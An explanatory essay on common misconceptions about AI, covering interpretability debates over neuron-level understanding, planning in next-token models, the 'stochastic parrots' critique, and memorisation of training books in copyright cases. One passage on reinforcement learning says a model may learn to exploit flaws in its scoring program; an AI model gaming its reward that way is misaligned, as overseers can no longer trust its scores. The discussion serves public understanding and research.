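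Anthropic's Jacobian lens translates activations in the middle of a model into words. To do this, it estimates how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. For the question about Dallas, a good lens would show "Texas" partway through the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and discards those that give noisy readings. It showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat this as a preliminary result, like one shared at a lab meeting.

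*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the lens, reports that Claude has a "small, privileged set of representations" that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. A tool like the lens, which reads the small set, could be very useful for catching a model planning something harmful and still explain little of the rest.

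### "Neural networks are already clean"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of almost 26,000 words published in October 2026, argues that the field had been too pessimistic from the start and that most neurons have a job a person can understand. Nick Cammarata, who wrote it, is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Goodfire, a company that hopes to sell tools for designing what models learn. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

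Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the classic evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, and concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads the car feature back out. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. MIT Technology Review covered the essay in "We were looking at it wrong". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of that article, reports that he now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars did so because both contain a V shape.

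Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. He also trained new versions with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons.

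For language models, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most of the apparent muddle comes from neurons coming to respond to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

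*Media Monitor* reports that three researchers gave MIT Technology Review or its readers reasons for caution. Potts said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

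The image-model experiments are the strongest part of the essay because they test superposition against a specific alternative. The figures for language models are less certain. Cammarata calls them preliminary and says they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as "one thing". His own project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. The models, the tools and the criteria have all changed since then, so the jump to 90% doesn't measure three years' progress.

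Superposition could also be absent from the neurons but exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it would create too much interference in the neurons, but expects something like it in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, where the pressure to compress is greater. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, about 6.7 million neurons across 126 layers all pass information through lists of 16,384 numbers. Someone who labeled every neuron correctly could still struggle to follow the information passed between them.

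Other researchers have begun to measure how many neurons matter at once. In November, Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and others published a companion paper on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, the loss rose by just 2.9%. A group of newcomers, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then used the same 2.9% limit on 23 open models:

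| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed for each token | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest, 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share rose from about 8% to about 18% once inneratom-ai counted an always-active expert that the paper had left alone. These results don't test whether Cammarata's labels are right, which the group plans to study separately. But even if every label were perfect and ten words long, a list of the neurons behind a single token of Gemma's output would run to nearly three million words. Particular behaviours can need far fewer neurons, such as the 100 for subject-verb agreement.

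*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites the essay as the motivation for studying neurons and their circuits directly. Earlier researchers had also taken this approach and found neurons that adjust a model's confidence, as well as small groups of neurons that do arithmetic by rules of thumb, such as detecting the range a number falls in.

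### What 90% and 0.01% measure

A percentage of understanding is meaningless unless we know what it is a percentage of, and the published figures measure very different things. A newspaper reader who doesn't know this could easily think that Cammarata and Hilton disagree by a factor of 9,000.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 90% | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that Cammarata judges to have one main job |
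| About 25% | Prompts on which Anthropic's circuit tracing gave satisfying insight |
| Under 10%, or under 1% | Computation needed to train a model as good as one with an autoencoder inserted, by Bushnaq's 2024 estimate |
| Under 0.1% | Yudkowsky and Soares's guess at progress towards the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had |
| Under 0.01% | "Inner workings" of the best models, according to Hilton |

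Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they didn't calculate their figure. *Media Monitor* reports Hilton's figure without a unit, so it could refer to parameters, behaviours, or how much of a model's performance an explanation can reproduce.

The share of a model that is understood can be very high by one measure and very low by another. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with 15,360 parameters. Two ten-word labels per neuron, one for each pole, would give one word for every 768 parameters. Someone could reach 100% by Cammarata's measure by labelling every neuron, and still know almost nothing about the exact strengths of the connections, which determine what the neurons do together. But as with the litre of air described earlier, a useful explanation may not need that detail.

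For someone deciding whether to trust a model, it would be more useful to know how often researchers can examine a model's internals and predict what it will do on a kind of input they haven't tried, and how often they can remove a fault without causing others. Nobody has published a general figure for either, and none of the percentages in the table measure them.

### A sentence between mystery and mastery

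"Nobody understands how AI works" misleads listeners who take it to mean that the technology can't be studied, or that its makers can't be expected to explain their decisions about training data and system prompts. Adding "fully" makes the sentence true, but nobody fully understands the weather or digestion either, and a listener may think that only the last few details are missing.

"Experts only partly understand how AI works" is two words longer than the original and covers all four kinds of understanding. With more space, a writer could say, "Developers know how they trained the model and can inspect every calculation it makes, but they can explain only some of its answers."

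## The claim that AI only predicts the next word

People who say that AI only predicts the next word are offering a complete explanation of AI. Critics often use the claim, or the phrase "glorified autocomplete", to argue that a chatbot can't plan or reason. The claim is accurate for most chatbots except for the word "only".

### The probability of a whole text

A language model such as Llama writes one token at a time, and pretraining rewards it only for the probability it gives to the token that really comes next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of an entire text:

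P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the upright bar means "given". Suppose a story has reached the words "For lunch she ate", and the next noun will be "apple" with probability 0.7 or "pear" with probability 0.3. The token "an" then has probability 0.7, and "apple" is certain to follow it. If the sentence ends there half the time, the probability of "an apple" followed by a full stop is 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.35. The losses for the three tokens are 0.36, 0 and 0.69, which add up to 1.05, the negative logarithm of 0.35.

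Lowering the loss on single tokens therefore raises the probability of whole texts. Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that the two goals are equivalent if we ignore computation.

### Why "an" depends on "apple"

In the lunch example, the model has to give a probability for "an" before any noun has appeared. The best it can do depends on how likely each noun is:

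| How the model predicts the article | Probability of "an" | Average loss on the article |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the nouns that could follow | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Treats "a" and "an" as equally likely | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Assumes "an" is rare, as it is in English generally | 0.15 | 1.38 |

Training favours a model that takes later words into account when doing so lowers the loss. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study gives an example. Asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude has to select "astronomer" before it can correctly begin its answer with "An".

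The arithmetic alone doesn't prove that a model looks ahead. The model could have learned that "an" often follows phrases like "for lunch she ate" without representing apples. To find out whether it looks ahead, researchers have to change something inside the model.

"Predicts the next word" describes a model's task, but doing that task well can require arithmetic, even when nobody has asked for a sum. Anthropic researchers examined a text that cites a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next thing to predict is the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used some of the same features here as when it added 36 and 59. When they replaced a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with one for numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

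### Choosing the rhyme first

The same team used poetry to test whether the model looks further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Circuit tracing showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. The team had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and then finding a word that rhymed.

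The researchers then changed those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" and dropped the comparison with a starving animal. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

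The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it studied. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some features. The evidence also came from one commercial model whose parameters outsiders can't inspect.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran a simpler experiment on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters:

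1. Average the model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "sick", do the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and subtract one average from the other.
2. Add one and a half times the difference to the activations at a single token, at the end of a new first line.
3. Let the model write the second line without further interference.
4. Remove the first line and the last word of the second, and ask the model to fill in the missing word.

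Normally, one model followed a line about a brick house with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After the change, it wrote "enduring sun and rain". In all but the weakest models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes had without interference. It also tended to return in the fourth step, with the first line removed, so the words in the middle of the second line must have been leading up to it.

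The same method answers the question about "an". Maar and colleagues asked models questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and changed the activations at the question mark. When the change pushed a model from "eye" towards "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, before either noun had appeared. This happened in all 23 models, though planning was weaker in the small ones.

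TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the rhyme finding contradicted the view of AI models as autocomplete machines that only predict the next word. That is half right, because Claude still produced the couplet one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But the experiment showed that a word it hadn't yet written had influenced those probabilities, which is more than people usually mean by "autocomplete". The result is modest evidence of planning, since a couplet is short and requires little of it.

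### What a good enough predictor must get right

Cao and Vempala asked what follows if a model becomes very good at predicting single tokens. Their theorem is about a checker, a program that reads a passage and the k tokens after it, then tries to tell whether those tokens came from a model or from the training text. A checker can easily detect old phone-style autocomplete, which looks only at the last couple of words, because autocomplete's text soon becomes ungrammatical.

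Suppose a checker flags 30% of a model's continuations but only 10% of the real ones, an advantage of 0.2. With k = 10, multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by e^−0.2, or about 0.82, and rescaling the rest lowers the model's average loss per token by at least 0.2²/(4 × 10) = 0.001. The improved model is slightly larger because it contains the checker. So if the best model of that larger size doesn't lower the loss by 0.001, no such checker can exist.

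The developer never has to know what the checker would have looked for. It might have been grammar, or the steps of a calculation. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the next-token loss is enough to make a model's next k tokens indistinguishable from the training text, up to any chosen small advantage. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a recurrent neural network, an older design that carries forward a working memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention.
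- Training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of that size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.
- The checker has limited size and running time, and it judges only k new tokens at once.
- The passages come from the same source as the training text, so the theorem promises nothing about unfamiliar prompts.

The model size the theorem requires grows moderately with k, but its limit on the model's running time grows exponentially. One of Cao and Vempala's examples shows why the running time matters. A person can easily write training text of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are …" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model continuing the sentence gets only the product, and nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer. Real models will therefore fail once the numbers are big enough, however much text they are trained on.

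Some sceptics extend this point to reasoning in general. Maar and colleagues quote an argument from 2024 that a system taking constant time for each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Constant time per token seriously limits what a model can work out before its next token, but the objection is weaker for models such as Olmo 3 Think, which write out intermediate steps. A model that writes a thousand tokens of working runs its whole network a thousand times before it answers.

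### Rewarding success

A perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes in the right proportions. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If 80% of the answers in the training text were wrong, pretraining would push a model to give "5 cents" a probability of 0.2 and no higher.

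Reinforcement learning on scored tasks has a different goal. Suppose the right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average score equals p, the probability of the right answer. Let a single parameter θ control p, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ).

- Starting point: θ = −1.39 and p = 0.2
- Slope of the pretraining loss: p − 0.2 = 0, so pretraining makes no change
- Slope of the average score: p × (1 − p) = 0.16
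- After one upward step, with a step size of 1: θ = −1.23 and p ≈ 0.227

Further training steps bring p closer to 1. The model still outputs a probability for each token, but "predict" now describes this poorly, because the training uses the model's own answers and their scores instead of existing text for it to forecast.

"Trained to predict the next word" is an incomplete description of the leading systems of 2026. It describes their first and largest stage of training, but they are also trained on scored tasks. In that training, a model learns whatever raises its score, which may include exploiting flaws in the scoring program.

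Lin also points out that the program that runs a chatbot may treat some of the model's tokens as a command, such as a database query, and then paste the result into the text for the model to continue. The model is still generating the next token at each step, but the whole system can look something up and correct itself. Lin criticises the Association for Psychological Science for warning authors that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible", because he thinks the wording encourages people to see these models as mere producers of text. The warning is true, but it would be more useful if it included advice to check such content against the original sources.

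### Writing in another order

Some language models don't generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models, such as Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion from 2025, start with blanks or noise and refine many positions at once over several passes. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

The probability formula works in any order. A model that picked the noun first would write "apple" with probability 0.7 and then put "an" before it with certainty, for the same total of 0.7. Writing from left to right is a very successful design choice, but the formula doesn't require it. "AI" also covers much more than language models. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and doesn't write text.

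### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known version of the dismissive view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. *In defense of stochastic parrots* illustrates the term with poker, where any one hand is random but many deals follow a known pattern.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) is mostly about the energy and money that ever larger models consume, web text that overrepresents some groups, and research spent on beating tests of language understanding. The parrot metaphor appears in a passage about how readers are so used to treating words as someone's message that they find meaning in any fluent text. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues write that a language model stitches together pieces of language it has seen "without any reference to meaning". They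 describe the arrest of a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post saying "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Fluent output can hide such errors, and there is no person behind the words. In a Tech Brew (2021) interview, Bender explained the metaphor as a warning not to be fooled.

They argue that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model has no access to the meanings because its training text contains only the forms. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment about a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people. The octopus learns to imitate their messages, but it has never seen anything they write about, so it can't help when one of them asks how to fight off a bear.

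People soon used the phrase as a judgment on AI as a whole. Sam Altman of OpenAI tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Tyson says in *LLM?* that Bender thinks the tweet missed the point. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a public debate in which one side was named after the parrot. Lin treats the phrase as a narrow argument that became a folk theory once people repeated it without the rest of the paper.

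Bender has also made broader claims than the paper did. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that in a 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, she compared a chatbot to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers, and said that correct output is "just by chance". Taken literally, this is false. The sum of two two-digit numbers can take 179 values, so a blind guess would be right about once in 179 tries. Claude got 36 + 59 right because it had circuits that computed the answer. Bender's claim is more defensible if it means that nothing in plain next-token training distinguishes true sentences from equally common false ones, but training that scores answers to mathematics problems does make that distinction.

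"Stitching together" word sequences is also a poor description of what researchers have found inside models. Anthropic's team asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and many of the same features were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Memorised English phrases couldn't produce the Chinese answer. Anthropic overreaches in the other direction when its plain-language summary describes "a shared abstract space where meanings exist". The experiment shows that some representations don't belong to any one language, but it doesn't settle whether they count as meanings, which Bender disputes.

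### What a proof can settle

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson, a computer scientist, meant the title as a joke about the term "stochastic parrots", but many readers took it literally and scolded him for belittling the models.

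A sceptic can accept that an AI's proof is valid and still argue that the AI doesn't grasp what it means. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a sequence without knowing what a prime number is. A system that is very good at handling form but has no grasp of meaning ought therefore to do well at formal proof. This is probably the best current defence of the sceptical view, and no proof, however long, could refute it.

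Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With just 100 steps and ten options at each, there would be 10^100 possible sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Haphazard stitching could not produce a proof millions of lines long, even with a perfect checker to reject the failures. Bender told TIME that nobody can expect a system to learn "stuff that's not in its training data". She is right if she meant private facts that no text contains. But if she meant that a model can only return what it has read, the proof is a counterexample, because nobody had written it before.

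The proof doesn't show that next-token pretraining was enough, since the leading models also go through reinforcement learning. It also doesn't make an ordinary chatbot answer trustworthy, because most answers come without a checker. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses language models heavily in research, finds that they still need "considerable supervision". Idrissi asks two or three other models to attack a promising argument, then reads it critically and doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive. The 2021 paper's warnings about cost, bias and text that nobody is accountable for would be just as strong if every model understood every word.

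Salvaggio earlier argued that chatbots respond to text by generating similar text. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* describes him "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when he writes about groups of AI agents, which he prefers to call "stochastic flocks". The new phrase still emphasises probability but allows that the behaviour of a whole system may need its own description.

### Dropping the "only"

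"Most chatbots write one word at a time" is two words longer than "AI only predicts the next word", but it describes what a user can see without implying that the model computes nothing about later words. A writer with more space could say, "Chatbots first learn to predict text and then to give answers that score well, and they write one word at a time, sometimes with a later word already chosen."

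## The claim that a model is a copy of its training data

In 2023, artists who sued the makers of AI image generators described one such generator, Stable Diffusion, as a "collage tool". That year, the writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT in The New Yorker as "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". Others say that a chatbot memorises all the text it is trained on. AI companies reply that a model stores no text and only learns patterns. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same disagreement in court, where authors call language models giant copy machines and companies say the models contain only "statistical correlations".

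A model is far too small to hold all its training data, but some models hold entire books.

### Too small to hold everything

In 2022, Emad Mostaque, then head of the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had "squished" two billion images, 100 terabytes in all, into a file of two to four gigabytes. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) quotes the remark as an example of how developers talk about compression. That file size is one or two bytes per image, and a byte is enough for a single letter. The model therefore has no room to store pieces of most of the images, as it would need to do to make collages from them.

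The information needed to record a text, in addition to the model, can be measured in bits. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, recording that token takes one bit, or one yes-or-no answer. A probability of one eighth takes three bits. This is the loss from earlier, with logarithms to base 2. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer additional bits it takes to record it.

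Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this idea to measure how much a model can store:

1. Generate sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, and there are no patterns to learn.
2. Train a small model on the sequences, then calculate how many bits it would still take to record each token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the answer is one, so the model has stored the other ten.
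3. Add up the stored bits, and repeat with larger datasets until the total stops rising.

The total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so a model of that size could store about 0.017 bits per training token.

Suppose a model that knows language well, but has not memorized a particular text, needs three bits per token to record that text. Recording all 15 trillion training tokens exactly would then take 5.6 terabytes, about 180 times what the model can store.

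Morris and colleagues measured the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter on models with at most 20 million parameters, and Lemley and Cooper warn that it is easy to mistake for a fact about all language models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test with random labels that gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. An earlier estimate, based on stored facts, was about 2 bits. These figures are also lower limits, because better training might store more. An argument that a model is too small to hold a copy of its training data needs an upper limit.

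A model can't store more data than fits in its file. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. That is a fortieth of the 5.6 terabytes of training data, so the claim that the model memorises everything is false.

### How an average can hide a whole book

Training doesn't divide a model's storage evenly across tokens. If it did, 0.017 bits per token would preserve nothing recognisable. At three bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 300,000 bits, which is one part in 840,000 of the 70-billion-parameter model's estimated capacity. The model could therefore store the novel perfectly without visibly changing the average.

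Repetition strongly influences which texts a model stores. A passage that appears on a thousand web pages in the training data contributes to the loss a thousand times, so storing it lowers the total loss much more than storing a passage that appears once.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When the training set was large enough, the models could complete passages from it no more often than passages outside it. But ordinary training sets contain many copies of famous books and even more copies of famous quotations, which is why Nikolić could use recall of *Hamlet* and the Bible to estimate model sizes.

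### Measuring recall

Researchers use "memorisation" for what a model's parameters hold and "extraction" for retrieving it as text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for claiming extraction as a matching run of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches may be common phrases. Repeating a sentence from the user's prompt is not extraction, because the chatbot has only followed instructions.

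Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers had used for training. They picked half the books at random. The rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. The test had four steps:

1. Take 100 tokens from a book and give the model the first 50.
2. Multiply the model's probabilities for the next 50 tokens to get the chance that it would reproduce them exactly.
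3. Count those 50 tokens as recalled if the chance is at least one in a thousand.
4. Move ten characters forward and repeat, which takes about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

The score for a book is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one recalled stretch.

The one-in-a-thousand threshold requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens. At three bits per token, the chance of producing 50 unmemorised tokens exactly is about one in 10^45. The researchers also tested books published in 2025, after the data for the Llama models had been collected. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in those books came close to the threshold.

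The results varied widely. The table gives the share of each book that each of three models recalled, at two thresholds stricter than the minimum. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | First *Harry Potter* book, chance of 1% or more | Same book, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | Same book, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
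| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A model's size accounts for only part of the variation in how much of a book it recalls. At the minimum threshold, Llama 3.1 70B recalled about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba recalled about 4% and 6%. All three had trained on that book and on Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Recall also depends on how much of the book the researcher supplies. With prompts of 800 tokens instead of 50, Llama's recall of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

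Most models recalled little or nothing of most books, so averages are low. Llama 3.1 70B's recall rate for random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%. The rate would be the same if a model had memorised one book in 170 completely and nothing from the others. AI companies cite low averages like this as evidence that memorisation is a rare bug, but a novelist can't use an average to find out whether a model memorised their book.

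Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all 304 pages of the first *Harry Potter* book when given only its first few words. The output had a match score of 99.2% against the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or American spellings such as "Mom" for "Mum".

Lemley and Cooper describe what happened when the same model was given the opening of *Sandman Slim*. It generated a different story but named the hero correctly, although the prompt hadn't mentioned him. The model had stored something about the book without storing its text. "Copy" is the wrong word for that, and "only patterns" is a poor description because the model produced a specific character's name.

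### Newer results and a disputed one

Later work suggests these figures are too low. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts passages that differ slightly from the original. According to Lemley and Cooper, many apparent failures in the exact-match tests were near copies. A failed exact-match test is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a passage.

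Researchers have also recovered long, nearly exact passages of books from several companies' commercial models, though results varied by product. A company's filters can stop a chatbot from displaying memorised text, so tests of a product may underestimate how much the underlying model has memorised.

Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that retrained versions of leading models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues this figure isn't valid. The method counts any five-word match, such as "two cups on the table", and marks every place in the book where that phrase occurs. The prompts may also have given away some of the wording, and the paper has no control test on books the models couldn't have seen.

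Cooper helped develop a rival method, so he isn't neutral, but anyone can check the five-word rule against the paper's definition. He accepts that the paper also contains real extraction, including runs of hundreds of words from some books. He went public because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the paper.

### How good is the blurry JPEG?

A JPEG is a compressed image that discards some detail to save space. Chiang's comparison of a language model to a JPEG is accurate in that the model is much smaller than its training data and has lost most of the detail. The comparison also helps explain why a chatbot can give a plausible but wrong version of text it was trained on.

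Comparing a model to a blurry JPEG of its training data wrongly suggests that the blur is roughly even. Lemley and Cooper prefer an amended version in which "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry". Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has memorized *Harry Potter* almost perfectly but little of *Sandman Slim*.

The word "compression" causes further confusion. A language model can help to compress any text it predicts well, including tomorrow's newspaper, which it can't contain, whereas a JPEG of one photograph doesn't help to store another. So a computer scientist who calls a model a compressor may mean only that it predicts text well, while a listener imagines that it stores books the way a zip file does.

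Outside the courts, thinking of a model as a store of copied text can direct attention to the wrong risk. Lin criticises publishers' guidelines that warn authors about AI reproducing chunks of existing text. He thinks the guidelines play down more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments, which a search for matching words won't catch.

### Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in Germany and England ruled a week apart on whether a model contained copies of particular works. If a model contains a copy, making or downloading the model may infringe copyright even if nobody asks it for the work.

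In the German case, GEMA, a society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with web search turned off, and the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, produced recognisable versions with some changes. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data, and that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set.

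The Munich court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025, in the translation by the English case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*). The judges compared the models to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy even though it discards part of the recording. They didn't require GEMA to identify the parameters that held a given song.

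OpenAI tried to show that users can steer a model into producing almost anything. It set a model thirteen small puzzles whose answers, run together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this helped GEMA, because a plain request for the lyrics involves no such steering. The court also ruled out chance, given the length and complexity of the lyrics. Its technical account goes further than the evidence when it defines memorisation as a complete adoption of the training data, because altered lyrics don't prove that the models held complete ones. The ruling didn't depend on the lyrics being complete, since a recognisable version was enough in law.

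The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025). She described the model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

TechnoLlama's blog post *Getty Images v Stability AI* says that a similar paragraph in the ruling prompted many social media posts. But the word "those" limits the finding to Getty's works, so it doesn't establish that image models never store images. Lemley and Cooper cite research in which some training images were recovered from Stable Diffusion.

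The Munich and London courts had different systems, evidence and laws in front of them, so their different rulings don't show that only one court understood the technology.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| System | Language models behind a chatbot | An image generator |
| Evidence about the model | Recognisable lyrics in reply to simple questions | Both sides agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training images |
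| Legal question | Did the models contain reproductions, in any form? | Was the model an "infringing copy" brought into the UK? |

Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a law firm's account, reports the agreement about the weights. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty had also dropped its claims about training and outputs by the time of the trial, having accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim relied on a rule about importing and dealing in goods. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that copying during the making of the model was enough. Smith disagreed, and held that a model that had never stored or reproduced the works couldn't be an infringing copy of them.

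The description of the model therefore mattered more in London, where the agreed account left Getty able to argue only about what the law meant. In Munich, OpenAI's description of its model as containing only patterns didn't help, even when the court took it at face value. The judges held that it was enough if statistical information from training allowed a model to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduced the lyrics.

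German law added another difficulty for OpenAI. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied an exception for text and data mining to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to the training itself.

Hogan Lovells lists an appeal in the Getty case as pending, and the Munich decision was also under appeal when Lemley and Cooper published their article in July 2026. No US court had yet decided whether a model is itself a copy, they wrote. They think US courts will most likely treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider this an unsatisfying policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits but had no clients at the time of the article.

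Whether a model counts as a copy matters legally because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work and can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include models. Cooper and colleagues point out that it is harder for authors to sue as a group when a model holds one author's novel in full and almost nothing of another's.

### What to say instead

"A model learns patterns and memorises some examples" is true of language models and image generators, and it is one word shorter than "A model is a copy of its training data". A journalist with more space could write, "A chatbot's model can repeat only a small part of its training text word for word, but that part may include an entire famous book."

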